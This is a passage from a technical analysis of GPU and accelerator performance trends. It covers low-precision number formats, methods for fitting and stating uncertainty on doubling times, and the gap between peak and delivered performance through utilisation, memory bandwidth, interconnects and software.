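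Very short formats also need extra information stored with the numbers. In NVIDIA's NVFP4, each block of 16 four-bit numbers shares an eight-bit scale factor, which brings the average to 4.5 bits per number. With two-bit numbers and the same scale factor, the average would be 2.5 bits, so halving the bits in each number would shrink the data only 1.8-fold.

According to The Next Platform, Dally said that simply moving from FP8 to FP4 makes accuracy "drop precipitously". One remedy Dally proposed was to give each group of 16 to 64 numbers its own scale factor, so that a few large values don't force all the others to round to zero.

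Low-precision performance can still rise without a shorter format. The shortest format on NVIDIA's Rubin is four bits, as on Blackwell, but Rubin's dense FP4 rate is 3.5 times Blackwell's, while its dense 16-bit rate is only 1.6 times as high. Designers can therefore keep the lowest-precision trend going for a while by giving FP4 more of the chip, until there is little other hardware left to replace.

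### Weighting operations by their length

A fourth rule is to compare chips by total processing performance, the dense rate times the number of bits, as the US export rules do. For the H100:

| Format and unit | Dense rate | Bits | Rate × bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP32, vector | 67 TFLOP/s | 32 | 2,100 |
| FP16, vector | 130 TFLOP/s | 16 | 2,100 |
| FP16, matrix | 990 TFLOP/s | 16 | 15,800 |
| FP8, matrix | 1,980 TFLOP/s | 8 | 15,800 |

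Switching from FP16 to FP8 on the matrix units leaves the bit-weighted score unchanged, because the rate doubles as the number length halves. Moving from vector to matrix units still raises the score more than sevenfold. Bit-weighting therefore removes gains that come only from shorter numbers but keeps the gain from matrix units.

The P100 scores about 340 in either FP32 or FP16. The B300 scores 56,000 in FP4, a 165-fold rise that implies a doubling every 1.3 years. This doubling time is between those from the fixed-length and lowest-precision rules for the same period.

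The measure worked better as a format-neutral yardstick before designers began to favour FP4:

| Chip | 16-bit rate × 16 | FP4 rate × 4 |
|---|---|---|
| H100 | 15,800 | not supported |
| B300 | 36,000 | 56,000 |
| Rubin | 64,000 | 140,000 |
| AMD MI455X | 80,000 | 161,000 |

Rubin's peak rate in its fastest format is 2.5 times the B300's, but its 16-bit rate is only 1.8 times as high. To exclude the effect of the extra emphasis on FP4, a researcher has to compare chips in the same format, which means returning to a 16-bit trend.

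Bit-weighting also assumes that an operation's value is proportional to its length in bits, so four FP4 operations count the same as one FP16 operation. But for a developer, an FP4 operation is nearly as useful as an FP16 one if the model tolerates the rounding, and useless if it doesn't.

### Formats used for training in 2026

New formats take years to spread. Epoch AI's *Widespread adoption of new numeric formats took 3-4 years in past cycles* (2025) searched papers and code for the training formats of 837 notable models and identified 272 of them. FP16 and BF16 each took about three years to reach half of new models and became the default within five. In May 2025, BF16 was the standard and FP8 was emerging. Epoch AI expected FP8 to become the standard by around 2028 if it followed the same pattern.

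The largest laboratories may be further along in adopting new number formats than is publicly known. They disclose little about recent models, and Epoch AI found that early adopters of new formats tended to train models with unusually high compute.

Developers already use FP8 to train large models. *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025) describes it as a popular format for faster training. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes an FP8 training framework that also prepares the DeepSeek model for FP4. Late in training, the software rounds some of the model's weights to FP4, then converts them back to FP8 for the calculations. The model learns to tolerate four-bit weights, but the calculations run at the chip's FP8 rate, so a trend in FP4 performance would overstate the speed of this kind of training.

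FP8 does not always deliver its full theoretical gain either. The H100's peak FP8 rate is twice its BF16 rate, but the benchmarks Lockwood describes in *low precision training* show a much smaller speedup in training. Unlike Blackwell, the H100 lacks hardware support for giving small blocks of FP8 numbers their own scale factors, so software has to apply them during the matrix multiplication.

Training with FP4 arithmetic is newer. *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* reported what it called the first successful four-bit training of billion-parameter models on trillions of tokens (the word fragments that language models process), with accuracy comparable to that of FP8 training. In June 2026, NVIDIA reported using the format to pretrain Nemotron 3 Ultra, a 550-billion-parameter model, on 20 trillion tokens.

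To measure how much accuracy was lost by using FP4, NVIDIA copied the model at three points during training and trained each copy for another 74 billion tokens in BF16. The FP4 model's training loss, the prediction error that training minimises, was on average less than 0.4% higher than the copies'. The gap at the last point was only 0.03%, but training had become unstable in both formats by then, so this figure is weak evidence that the gap closes over time. Switching to BF16 did not stop the instability, which suggests that FP4 did not cause it.

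NVIDIA trained only part of the model in FP4, keeping the last 15% of the layers, the attention projections and several other parts in higher precision. Agrusa, Panferov and colleagues (*What Matters for NVFP4 Training?*, 2026) tested whether such exceptions are necessary. When every layer used FP4, their improved method failed on an 8-billion-parameter model after about 300 billion tokens. With the last 15% of layers in BF16, the same model completed a trillion tokens with a loss less than 1.2% above that of full BF16 training. A 30-billion-parameter model finished with a gap below 0.81%.

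Small experiments can miss this kind of failure. Agrusa and colleagues found that weaker methods often looked better at first, and that the methods' ranking settled only well after 150 billion tokens. Earlier work had trained small models for shorter periods with every layer in FP4.

The layers kept in higher precision limit the speedup from FP4. If they account for 15% of the arithmetic and the rest runs in FP4 at four times the 16-bit rate, the whole calculation is 1 / (0.15 + 0.85 / 4) = 2.8 times as fast as in 16 bits. On Rubin, where dense FP4 is 8.75 times as fast as 16-bit arithmetic, the same split gives only about a fourfold speedup. Nemotron 3 Ultra kept other layers in higher precision too, so its speedup would be smaller.

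For training in 2026, the dense 16-bit matrix rate is still the safest basis for a trend. When a developer moves from BF16 to FP8, a forecaster can add one doubling, dated to when the developer switches rather than when the first FP8 chip appeared. Only part of the FP4 speedup counts for training, because some of the work has to stay in longer formats. For inference, the FP4 rate is a reasonable basis if the model keeps its accuracy at four bits.

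## Fitting the line and stating the uncertainty

After a researcher chooses the chips, dates and rates, a log-linear fit gives a doubling time, and the scatter of chips around the line gives an interval for it. Published intervals are often only a few tenths of a year wide, but they reflect only this scatter and leave out several larger sources of error.

### The model

The usual model is:

log2 P = a + b × t + error

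P is peak performance, t is the release date in years, and a is the height of the line at t = 0. The slope b is the number of doublings per year, so the doubling time is 1/b and annual growth is 2^b − 1. The error is a chip's distance from the line, measured in doublings. A chip with an error of +1 is twice as fast as the line predicts for its date.

Least squares, the standard fitting method, finds the a and b that minimize the sum of squared errors. Because the model uses logarithms, a chip 20% above the line counts the same whether it dates from 2007 or 2025. Del Sozzo and colleagues use natural logarithms instead of base 2, so their slope is b × ln 2, but the doubling time is the same.

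### Two ways to make an interval

Epoch AI calculated its 2023 interval with the bootstrap, which treats the dataset as a stand-in for all the datasets that might have been collected. Each of the 1,000 refits used 45 chips drawn with replacement from the original 45, so it left out about 16 on average. If a few chips determine the slope, the estimate changes sharply when they are missing, which widens the interval. The bootstrap needs no formula for the error in a doubling time, and its interval can be asymmetric. Epoch AI's range of 2.1 to 2.6 years extends further above its estimate of 2.3 than below.

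Del Sozzo and colleagues calculated a standard error for the slope, which is the typical size of its sampling error. The ordinary formula assumes that chips scatter equally widely around the line at every date. In Epoch AI's column of 16-bit matrix rates, however, the fastest entry is less than three times as fast as the slowest in 2017 and 25 times as fast in 2023. The team therefore used robust standard errors, which allow the scatter to vary. *A Detailed Historical and Statistical Analysis of the Influence of Hardware Artifacts* (2024), a study of processor benchmark scores, handles the same problem by letting the noise in its model depend on each machine's configuration.

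To convert a standard error for the slope into one for the doubling time, the MIT researchers used the delta method, which approximates a curve by its tangent. In base 2 it gives:

standard error of doubling time = standard error of b / b²

A 5% error in the slope becomes about a 5% error in the doubling time. This approximation works well when the slope is estimated precisely. Otherwise, the true interval is lopsided, because a slope close to zero means a very long doubling time.

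Epoch AI's 2022 estimate of the slope for FP16 was 0.103 powers of ten per year, with a symmetric 95% interval of 0.052 to 0.155. Converting the two ends of that interval to doubling times gives the published interval of 1.94 to 5.83 years, around an estimate of 2.91. The delta method takes at least as much work and would have given about 1.5 to 4.4 years, missing much of the slow end.

The MIT study plots its intervals without listing the numbers, but we can roughly reconstruct them from its other statistics. For dense 16-bit performance across all 102 GPUs, the line accounts for 91% of the variation in log performance (R² = 0.91). In a fit with one explanatory variable, the slope divided by its ordinary standard error equals √(R² × (n − 2) / (1 − R²)), or about 32 here. The standard error is about 3% of the slope, so a 90% interval around the 1.43-year doubling time is roughly 1.36 to 1.51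 years. The robust interval may be somewhat wider or narrower.

### Five chips worked by hand

The following example is a new calculation, not a published estimate. It uses five rows of Epoch AI's table, one for a flagship chip from each NVIDIA datacenter generation since 2017. Rates are dense and in TFLOP/s. The last column shows how far each chip's 16-bit rate is from the fitted line.

| Chip | Release date | Years after V100 (t) | FP32, vector | FP16, matrix (P) | log2 P | Distance from FP16 line |
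|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V100 | June 21, 2017 | 0 | 16 | 120 | 6.91 | +4% |
| A100 | May 14, 2020 | 2.90 | 19 | 310 | 8.28 | −15% |
| H100 | September 20, 2022 | 5.25 | 67 | 990 | 9.95 | +6% |
| B200 | March 18, 2024 | 6.74 | 62 | 2,200 | 11.10 | +29% |
| Blackwell Ultra | August 22, 2025 | 8.17 | 80 | 2,500 | 11.29 | −17% |

The average t is 4.61 and the average log2 P is 9.51. For each chip, subtract these averages from its own values and multiply the two differences. The products add up to 24.12. The squared differences in t add up to 41.81. The slope is the ratio of the two sums:

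b = 24.12 / 41.81 = 0.577 doublings per year

The doubling time is 1/0.577 = 1.73 years, and growth is 49% a year.

The squared errors around the line add up to 0.277. Dividing by 3 (five chips minus the two fitted numbers, a and b) and taking the square root gives a typical error of 0.304 doublings. Dividing that by √41.81 gives a standard error of 0.047 for the slope. With only five chips, a 90% interval extends 2.35 standard errors each way instead of the usual 1.64. The 90% interval is therefore 0.466 to 0.688 for the slope, and 1.5 to 2.1 years for the doubling time.

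The same steps for FP32 on the vector units give a slope of 0.319, a doubling time of 3.1 years and growth of 25% a year. The standard error is larger, at 0.070, because the FP32 rate hardly rose from the V100 to the A100, then more than tripled, then fell slightly with the B200. The 90% interval runs from 2.1 to 6.5 years. The delta method would have given an interval of 1.5 to 4.8 years.

| Series | Doubling time | 90% interval | Growth per year |
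|---|---|---|---|
| FP16, matrix units | 1.7 years | 1.5 to 2.1 | 49% (38% to 61%) |
| FP32, vector units | 3.1 years | 2.1 to 6.5 | 25% (11% to 40%) |

The two intervals overlap slightly at about 2.1 years, but the two rates can still differ. A lack of overlap is enough to show a difference, as Del Sozzo and colleagues point out, but it isn't necessary. Both series cover the same chips on the same dates, so a line fitted to the ratio of the matrix rate to the vector rate tests the difference more directly. Its slope is 0.26, with a 90% interval of 0.11 to 0.41. This interval excludes zero, so matrix performance did grow faster.

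The bootstrap works poorly on a sample this small. Resampling five chips with replacement gives only 126 different samples, and five of those repeat a single chip, so they have no defined slope.

The meaning of "sampling error" is also unclear here, because the five chips are not a random sample from a larger population of NVIDIA flagships. One interpretation is that a chip's exact performance and release date depend partly on chance events, such as a product delay or a late change in clock speed. The interval then estimates how much the slope would vary if those events had gone differently. Readers need this interval if they use the slope as evidence about an underlying growth rate, but not if they only want to describe what NVIDIA released between 2017 and 2025.

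### Start and end dates

The doubling time calculated from only the V100 and Blackwell Ultra is 1.9 years. Starting from the earlier P100 (21 TFLOP/s, without matrix units) instead shortens it to 1.4 years, because this adds the whole performance jump from matrix units but only 14 months to the period.

A fitted line changes in the same way. Adding the P100 to the five chips shortens the estimated doubling time from 1.7 to 1.4 years, with a 90% interval of 1.1 to 1.9. The five-chip estimate is near the top of that interval, even though the two fits have five chips in common.

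Moving the other end of this series has a smaller effect. Without Blackwell Ultra, the four remaining chips give a doubling time of 1.6 years. Using only the last three chips, starting with the H100, gives 2.2 years. A series that stops just after a big release appears to grow faster than one that stops just before the next.

The oldest and newest chips have the most influence on the slope. In the five-chip fit, the V100 accounts for half of the slope's denominator (41.81), while the H100, near the middle of the date range, accounts for 1%. Mistakenly entering the sparse rate for the H100 would shorten the doubling time only from 1.73 to 1.69 years, but the same mistake for Blackwell Ultra would shorten it to 1.5 years. A researcher with limited time should therefore check the oldest and newest entries first.

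Refitting the line with one chip left out at a time is a quick way to check how much any single chip influences the result. The doubling time then varies between 1.6 and 1.8 years for FP16, and between 2.7 and 3.5 years for FP32. No single chip determines either result, though the FP32 trend is again less stable.

### Versions of one design

The standard formulas and the ordinary bootstrap both assume that chips' errors are independent, but versions of the same design have correlated errors. If one version of the V100 lies above the line, nearly all of the ten versions in Epoch AI's data do, so together they carry little more information than one chip.

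Counting the same chip more than once makes the uncertainty interval too narrow. If each of the five flagships appears four times in the data, the fitted line does not change, but the formula treats the data as 20 independent chips. The 90% interval for the doubling time then shrinks from 1.5–2.1 years to 1.6–1.8. Robust standard errors do not fix this, because they correct for unequal scatter, not repetition.

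In 2022 Epoch AI merged GPU versions with essentially identical specifications, such as the K40c and K40d, whereas Del Sozzo and colleagues list six models of the K40 separately. Their 102 GPUs belong to 12 generations of one to 16 models each. The reconstructed interval of 1.36 to 1.51 years is probably too narrow because it assumes that all 102 are independent.

A better bootstrap resamples whole generations. For the MIT data, each sample would consist of 12 generations drawn with replacement, including all the chips in each generation. About 35% of the samples would contain no Blackwell Ultra chip, and the slope would vary with which generations were drawn. The resulting interval would reflect how few separate designs there are.

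Having only twelve groups, and groups of widely differing sizes, are both known problems in statistics. *Cluster-Robust Inference* (2022), a guide to data that come in groups, draws on research on bootstrap methods designed for each. A simpler remedy is to keep one chip per generation, as in the five-chip example. But even generations are not fully independent. Blackwell Ultra is a revision of Blackwell, so those five chips are closer to four separate designs.

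### A line through all chips or along the frontier

Least squares estimates how the average chip in the dataset improves. To estimate how the best available chips improve, a researcher needs to fit a different line or select different chips.

Quantile regression for the 90th percentile penalises a chip above the line nine times as heavily as one the same distance below. This moves the line up until about a tenth of the chips are on or above it. Unlike a fit to selected chips, this method uses the whole dataset and doesn't require deciding which products count as flagships.

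This method gives a doubling time of 1.7 years when applied to all 59 entries in Epoch AI's column of 16-bit matrix rates, compared with 2.5 years for least squares on the same entries. The line passes through the V100 and the B100, a slower version of the B200, and four chips lie above it. The 1.7-year estimate agrees with the five-flagship estimate because NVIDIA's flagships were near the top of the market for the whole period.

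A changing mix of products can still flatten this line, though less than it would flatten a line through the average. The result also depends on the few chips near the line, so its uncertainty interval should come from a bootstrap over chip designs.

The other approach keeps only chips that set a new record when they came out. Epoch AI applies the same approach to data centers and finds that the computing capacity of the largest one has doubled every seven months since August 2024. In the 16-bit chip column, 12 chips set a record, from Google's TPU v2 in May 2017 to the B200 version used in NVIDIA's GB200 systems in June 2024. A line fitted to them gives a doubling time of 1.4 years. The TPU v2 counts as a record only because the column begins with it, and leaving it out raises the doubling time to 1.5 years.

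Another reason fits to record-setters tend to overestimate the growth rate is that the series ends at the latest record and leaves out any time since. Blackwell Ultra only matched the record in August 2025, so the column contains 14 months without progress that are missing from the series of 12 chips. Sampling the standing record at regular intervals, such as the end of each year, includes those months.

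Ordinary confidence intervals are unreliable for records of either kind because the errors are far from independent. Each record is higher than the last by definition, and a chip that holds the record for three years appears in three consecutive year-end values.

Some frontier samples still give almost as precise an estimate as much larger ones. Del Sozzo and colleagues fitted a line to each year's best GPU, only 18 chips in all, and estimated a doubling time of 1.32 years. The same reconstruction as before gives a 90% interval of about 1.2 to 1.4 years, hardly wider than the interval for all 102 GPUs. The interval is this narrow despite the smaller sample because the best chips lie closer to their fitted line (R² = 0.98) than the full set does to its own.

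### Whether growth was constant

A log-linear fit always returns one growth rate, even if growth sped up, slowed down or jumped. A high R² does not show that growth was constant, since almost any series that rises several thousandfold over two decades will lie fairly close to a line. The residuals, which are the errors around the line, are a better check because they should show no pattern over time if growth was constant.

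In the six-chip fit that includes the P100, the residuals jump between the first two chips and then decline slowly, as expected when a single line is fitted to data with a one-time step. The P100 is 45% below the line and the V100 is 74% above it. The A100, H100 and B200 are all moderately above the line, and Blackwell Ultra is 31% below it.

Residuals can also expose data problems. The B200 is 29% above the line fitted to the five flagships, the largest positive residual of the five and equivalent to about eight months' growth. The table lists the chip by its announcement date. Dating it six months later, as a rough allowance for the wait until customers could use it, would lengthen the doubling time only to 1.8 years but narrow the 90% interval to 1.6–2.0 years. Part of the apparent scatter in chip performance may therefore come from differences in how the table dates its entries.

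The Chow test checks formally for a break at a known date. It compares one line through all the data with separate lines before and after the break:

F = ((S − S₁ − S₂) / 2) / ((S₁ + S₂) / (n − 4))

S is the sum of squared errors for the single line, S₁ and S₂ are the sums for the separate lines, and n is the number of chips. Two lines always fit at least as well as one, but a large F means the improvement is greater than chance would usually produce.

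NVIDIA's introduction of matrix units in 2017 is a natural date to test. Five flagships from before it are the C2050, K20X, K40, M40 and P100, using FP32 rates for the first four because they have no FP16 circuits. (The K80 is left out because its two dies worked more like separate chips.) With the five later flagships, the results are:

| Chips | Doubling time | Sum of squared errors |
|---|---|---|
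| C2050 to P100 (2011 to 2016) | 1.4 years | 1.49 |
| V100 to Blackwell Ultra (2017 to 2025) | 1.7 years | 0.28 |
| All ten | 1.2 years | 5.43 |

F is 6.2, above the 5.1 needed for significance at the 5% level. The single line is steeper than either separate line because it also spans the nearly sixfold jump from the P100 to the V100. Neither half of the data supports the 1.2-year doubling time fitted to the whole period. The result is suggestive but not conclusive, since it rests on ten chips and is affected by the choice of flagships.

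The 5.1 threshold applies only because the break date comes from the history of the hardware. Trying every possible date and keeping the most striking one produces false breaks far more than 5% of the time, so that method needs a stricter threshold.

Growth rates in other AI trends have changed sharply. Epoch AI's *Compute trends across three eras of machine learning* found that the computation used to train AI models doubled about every 20 months before deep learning and about every six months afterwards, with the change occurring between 2010 and 2012. A single line fitted across both periods would give the wrong doubling time for each.

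Slowdowns are harder to establish because they depend on the most recent data points, which are few. Epoch AI reports that the computing capacity added worldwide each quarter grew about sixfold a year in 2023 and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. It sees some signs of a further slowdown, but these are not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull between chip generations. The same problem arises when comparing five flagship chips. Performance grew more slowly from the H100 to Blackwell Ultra than from the A100 to the H100, but each rate is based on only two or three chips.

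Failing to find a break does not prove that growth was constant. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022) fits a constant rate to improvements in image-recognition software, but cautions against treating that constancy as a finding because its data are too poor to test it. An alternative to a straight line is a trend whose slope can vary. *A Detailed Historical and Statistical Analysis of the Influence of Hardware Artifacts* fits one to processor benchmarks and lists a separate doubling time for each of a series of dates. This method needs far more data than a few flagships provide.

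### Sampling error and the spread between studies

An interval measures how much the result could vary within one set of choices, but results vary much more between sets. For dense 16-bit arithmetic, published doubling times include 1.43 years from Del Sozzo and colleagues, 1.9 years from Stanford HAI and 2.3 years on Epoch AI's current page. The longest of these is 60% longer than the shortest, while the reconstructed MIT interval extends only about 5% either way.

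The MIT estimate has a slope of 0.70 doublings a year, and Epoch AI's has a slope of 0.44. The gap is more than eleven times the reconstructed standard error of the MIT slope, so chance would be a very unlikely explanation even if repeated designs made the true standard error three times as large. The two groups measured different things, so adding data on more chips under either set of rules would narrow the intervals without bringing the estimates together.

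Researchers sometimes allow for this by judgement. In its 2022 analysis of performance per dollar, Epoch AI calculated a 95% interval of 2.24 to 2.72 years, but concluded only that doubling times below 2 years or above 3 years were implausible, which leaves a range twice as wide. A more transparent method is to repeat the fit with every reasonable combination of chips, dates and type of line, and publish all the results. For 16-bit matrix rates since 2017, changing only the chips or the type of line gives doubling times from 1.4 to 2.5 years. The five-chip interval of 1.5 to 2.1 years covers little more than half of that range.

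The published intervals also use different confidence levels. Epoch AI used 95% in 2022 and 90% in 2023, and the MIT study used 90%. In large samples, a 95% interval is about a fifth wider than a 90% one. For the five flagships, the difference is considerably larger, and the 95% interval is 1.4 to 2.3 years.

### What a published doubling time should include

At a minimum, a reader should expect:

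1. The number format, the type of circuit and whether the rates are dense or sparse.
2. The list of chips in the fit and the date of the data. Epoch AI updates its downloadable file daily, so the same fit can give a different answer a month later.
3. The number of separate designs as well as the number of chips.
4. The first and last release dates, and the result when either end moves by one generation.
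5. Whether the line describes the average chip or the frontier.
6. An interval, with its confidence level and the method behind it. Epoch AI's current 2.3 years and Stanford HAI's 1.9 years both come without one.
7. A plot of the residuals, or a test for a break at any known change in the hardware.
8. The result for at least one other reasonable selection of chips.

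## From peak to delivered performance

Chips running real workloads often deliver less than half of their peak performance. This doesn't matter for a doubling time if the gap is constant. If every generation delivered 40% of its peak, delivered performance would double exactly as fast as peak performance. The trend changes only if utilisation drifts. When utilisation goes from u₁ to u₂ over L years:

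1 / delivered doubling time = 1 / peak doubling time + log2(u₂ / u₁) / L

If peak performance doubles every 2.3 years, it grows by 0.435 doublings a year. A fall in utilisation from 50% to 35% over eight years would subtract 0.51 doublings in total, or 0.064 a year. Delivered performance would then grow by 0.371 doublings a year, doubling every 2.7 years. If utilisation instead rose from 35% to 50% over the same eight years, delivered performance would double every 2.0 years.

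Drift in utilisation matters most over short periods. The same fall over three years would lengthen the doubling time to 3.8 years. Utilisation also cannot exceed 100%, so a chip family that starts at 25% can gain at most two doublings by improving it, however long the period.

### Clocks and matrix multiplication

Under heavy load, chips often cannot hold the boost clock behind their stated peak. Pedersen, Ahn and colleagues (2026), in *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale*, report that the clock of an NVIDIA GPU can move by hundreds of megahertz several times a second, even during one steady calculation. The NVIDIA team estimates utilisation from two hardware readings:

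utilisation ≈ share of cycles with the matrix units busy × actual clock / maximum clock

If an H100's matrix units are busy in 60% of cycles and the clock averages 1,600 MHz, compared with a maximum of 1,830 MHz for those units, utilisation is about 52%. The calculation must use the matrix units' maximum clock, because dividing by the chip's general boost clock of 1,980 MHz would understate utilisation by 8%. *Architectural Trade-offs in the Energy-Efficient Era* (2026) lists a base clock of 1,665 MHz for the same chip. At that speed, even fully busy matrix units would reach only about 900 of their peak 990 TFLOP/s.

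The matrix units also do some useless work. They process matrices in tiles of fixed size, and if a matrix does not divide evenly, the software fills the last tiles with zeros. For matrices with at least 4,096 rows and columns, in multiples of 128, Pedersen and colleagues measured an average of 2–3% extra operations on the H100 and on Blackwell GPUs. Below 512 rows and columns, the overhead can exceed 50%.

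Large matrix products are the most favourable test of a datasheet, since they are the work that matrix units exist to do. The research firm SemiAnalysis ran such tests in *MI300X vs H100 vs H200 Benchmark* (2024):

| Chip | Format | Dense peak | Measured | Share of peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | BF16 | 989 TFLOP/s | about 720 TFLOP/s | 73% |
| MI300X | BF16 | 1,307 TFLOP/s | about 620 TFLOP/s | 47% |
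| H100 | FP8 | 1,979 TFLOP/s | about 1,280 TFLOP/s | 65% |
| MI300X | FP8 | 2,615 TFLOP/s | about 990 TFLOP/s | 38% |

According to the datasheets, AMD's MI300X is 1.3 times as fast as the H100 in BF16, but it was 14% slower in these tests. The results date from late 2024, and AMD's software has improved since. The table also shows that moving from BF16 to FP8 sped up the H100 1.8-fold and the MI300X 1.6-fold, less than the 2-fold gain the datasheets imply.

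*Matching Workloads to Blackwell* (Zand, Nguyen and Runesha, 2026) provides a less direct test for NVIDIA's newer chips. Eight B300s running the image model ViT-Large in BF16 processed 47,700 images a second. The common version of this model needs about 123 billion operations per image, so if the researchers used that version, each GPU delivered about 730 TFLOP/s, a third of its peak. The same calculation gives 27% and 31% of peak for B200s in two different clusters. In the cluster where the researchers report power draw, both types of GPU drew at least 95% of their rated power, so a chip can be close to its power limit while far below its arithmetic peak.

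### Memory bandwidth and operations per byte

Before a chip can multiply two numbers, it has to fetch them from memory. Memory bandwidth is the amount of data that the chip can move to or from its main memory each second. The H100 has a 16-bit peak of about 990 TFLOP/s and a bandwidth of about 3.3 TB/s, so it can perform 300 operations in the time it takes to move one byte. A workload with fewer operations per byte leaves the arithmetic circuits waiting:

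highest possible rate = the smaller of peak performance and (bandwidth × operations per byte)

The neural-network layer described at the start, with 1,024 inputs, 4,096 outputs and a batch of 512 examples, takes 4.3 billion operations. In 16-bit numbers, its weights, inputs and outputs take up 13.6 MB. That is 315 operations per byte, just enough for an H100 to reach its peak rate. With one example instead of 512, the chip still has to read all the weights, so the layer takes more than half as long to run. The ratio falls to about 1 operation per byte, which limits the chip to 3.3 TFLOP/s, or 0.3% of peak.

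This problem arises whenever a language model generates text, because the chip has to read every weight the model uses for each token. A 16-bit weight occupies two bytes and is used in one multiply-add, which counts as two operations, per conversation. The ratio is therefore about one operation per byte for each conversation the chip serves at once, and an H100 would need about 300 simultaneous conversations to reach its peak. Even then, the chip also has to read each conversation's stored context separately.

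Comparing the H100 with the H200 isolates the effect of memory. The two chips have the same power limit, clocks and arithmetic peak, but the H200's bandwidth is about 45% higher, at 4.8 TB/s. In *AI Application Benchmarking* (2026), the H200 processed 2,149 images a second with the image-recognition model ResNet-50 at 700 watts, compared with 1,479 for the H100. That is also a 45% gain, but a trend in peak performance would not show it.

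Bandwidth has grown more slowly than peak performance over the long run. Epoch AI estimated in 2023 that the bandwidth of machine-learning chips doubled about every 4 years, with a 90% range of 3 to 5 years. Del Sozzo and colleagues found doubling times of 3.4 years for all NVIDIA datacenter GPUs and 2.7 years for the best GPU of each year. A workload that depends entirely on bandwidth would therefore have improved less than half as fast as 16-bit peak performance, which doubled every 1.43 years in the MIT study.

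The MIT researchers also found that 16-bit operations per byte rose 32.5% a year across all the GPUs and 30.2% a year for each year's best. Like the growth in peak performance, this growth includes a one-time gain from the move to matrix units. The table below divides each chip's dense 16-bit peak by its bandwidth, using the 80 GB version of the A100.

| Chip | Peak, 16-bit | Memory bandwidth | Operations per byte |
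|---|---|---|---|
| P100 (2016) | 21 TFLOP/s | 0.73 TB/s | 29 |
| V100 (2017) | 125 TFLOP/s | 0.9 TB/s | 140 |
| A100 (2020) | 312 TFLOP/s | 2.0 TB/s | 150 |
| H100 (2022) | 990 TFLOP/s | 3.3 TB/s | 300 |
| B300 (2025) | 2,250 TFLOP/s | 8 TB/s | 280 |
| Rubin (2026) | 4,000 TFLOP/s | 22 TB/s | 180 |

The ratio of peak 16-bit performance to memory bandwidth rose fivefold from the P100 to the V100, but only 1.3-fold in the nine years since. It fell from the H100 to Rubin because bandwidth doubled about every year and a half while the 16-bit peak doubled every two years. This has made it easier to keep NVIDIA's recent chips busy in 16-bit arithmetic.

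Comparisons that switch number formats give the opposite impression. *Why the Best GPU Doesn't Always Win*, an article from the venture capital firm Wing VC, states that the gap between compute and memory bandwidth widens with every generation, and that low-precision compute rose at least 56-fold from the A100 to Rubin while bandwidth rose 11-fold. The 56-fold rise matches the step from the A100's INT8 rate of 624 TOP/s to Rubin's dense FP4 rate. But a four-bit number takes half as much memory traffic as an eight-bit one, so bandwidth measured in numbers per second rose 22-fold, and compute outgrew it by a factor of 2.5 instead of 5.

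Trends in this kind of memory also don't apply to every accelerator, because some designs keep their data in memory on the chip itself. *The case for more fine grained tracking of compute for AI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives the example of Groq's LPU, which has no separate high-bandwidth memory but can move data at 150 TB/s.

### Links between chips

Large models run on many chips, which exchange intermediate results over connections that are slower than each chip's own memory. NVIDIA's NVLink connects H100s at 900 GB/s per chip, about a quarter of the H100's memory bandwidth. AMD's MI300X has seven links of 128 GB/s each, or 896 GB/s in total, according to *From Nominal Capacity to Deliverable Compute* (2026). The MI300X's 16-bit peak is a third higher than the H100's, so it has less bandwidth between chips for each operation.

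PCIe, the standard connection between a GPU and the rest of a server, has improved much more slowly than the chips. In Epoch AI's data, its bandwidth rose from 32 GB/s in 2011 to 128 GB/s in 2023, a doubling every six years. Without special links like NVLink, the utilisation of large clusters would probably have fallen steeply.

When a small model runs on too many chips, communication between them limits the gain in speed. Zand and colleagues split Llama-3-8B across eight GPUs, with each GPU computing part of every matrix product. Throughput rose only 12–30% above that of a single GPU, so each chip did about 15% as much work as it would have done alone. With the larger Llama-3-70B, eight GPUs were 2.5 times as fast as one. Splitting a model this way shortens the wait for each answer, but Zand and colleagues recommend running separate copies of the small model when total throughput matters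 more.

Connecting more chips with fast links can also raise the rate each one delivers. Wing VC, citing measurements by SemiAnalysis, reports that a B200 generated 941 tokens a second in an eight-GPU server and 4,130 in a 72-GPU rack. This evidence is second-hand, but the difference is more than fourfold, and the chip's datasheet peak is the same in both systems.

### Software

Specifications do not explain the largest differences between the B200 and the B300. The two have the same 16-bit peak in the MIT dataset, and the B300 has the higher power limit (1,100 watts instead of 1,000). Zand and colleagues tested both on image models in BF16, using eight GPUs, and recorded how much of its rated power each chip drew:

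| Model | B300 speed relative to B200 | B300 power, share of limit | B200 power, share of limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-Large | 1.21× | 95% | 97% |
| EfficientNet-B4 | 0.85× | 57% | 65% |
| ResNet-50 | 0.32× | 53% | 80% |
| ConvNeXt-Base | 0.18× | 36% | 76% |

The less power the B300 drew, the further it fell behind. The researchers conclude that it spent much of its time idle between kernels, the small programs that software launches on a GPU one after another. ViT-Large needs a few large matrix products, while ResNet-50 and ConvNeXt launch many small kernels. The images were already in the GPUs' memory, so slow data loading cannot be the cause.

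The remaining explanations are that launching each kernel takes too long, or that NVIDIA's library does not yet have well-tuned kernels for the new chip. The researchers could not tell which was right, but they describe a test. Recording the whole sequence of kernels once and replaying it removes nearly all the launch time, so if the B300 were still slow then, the kernels themselves would be the cause.

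Even identical chips can perform very differently. Two B300 servers in the same study ran different builds of vLLM, a program for serving language models, and one took 2.1 times as long as the other to produce the first token of an answer. A researcher who tested only the slower server could have mistaken a software problem for a limit of the chip. On ViT-Large, the B200 in the second cluster was 14% faster than the one in the first, and using it as the baseline shrinks the B300's lead from 21% to about 6%.

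### Utilisation in large training runs

Developers usually report model FLOP utilisation, which counts only the operations that a model's design requires:

utilisation = required operations / (number of chips × training time × peak performance per chip)

The peak in this formula must be the one for the number format that the developer trained in. In the table, the figures up to PaLM come from Google's 2022 paper on that model, and Llama's come from Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). The DeepSeek-V3 figures are calculated below.

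| Model | Chip | Main format | Utilisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (2020) | V100 | 16-bit | 21% |
| Gopher (2021) | TPU v3 | 16-bit | 33% |
| Megatron-Turing NLG (2022) | A100 | 16-bit | 30% |
| PaLM (2022) | TPU v4 | 16-bit | 46% |
| Llama 3.1 405B (2024) | H100 | 16-bit | 38% to 43% |
| DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | H800 | FP8 | about 17% |

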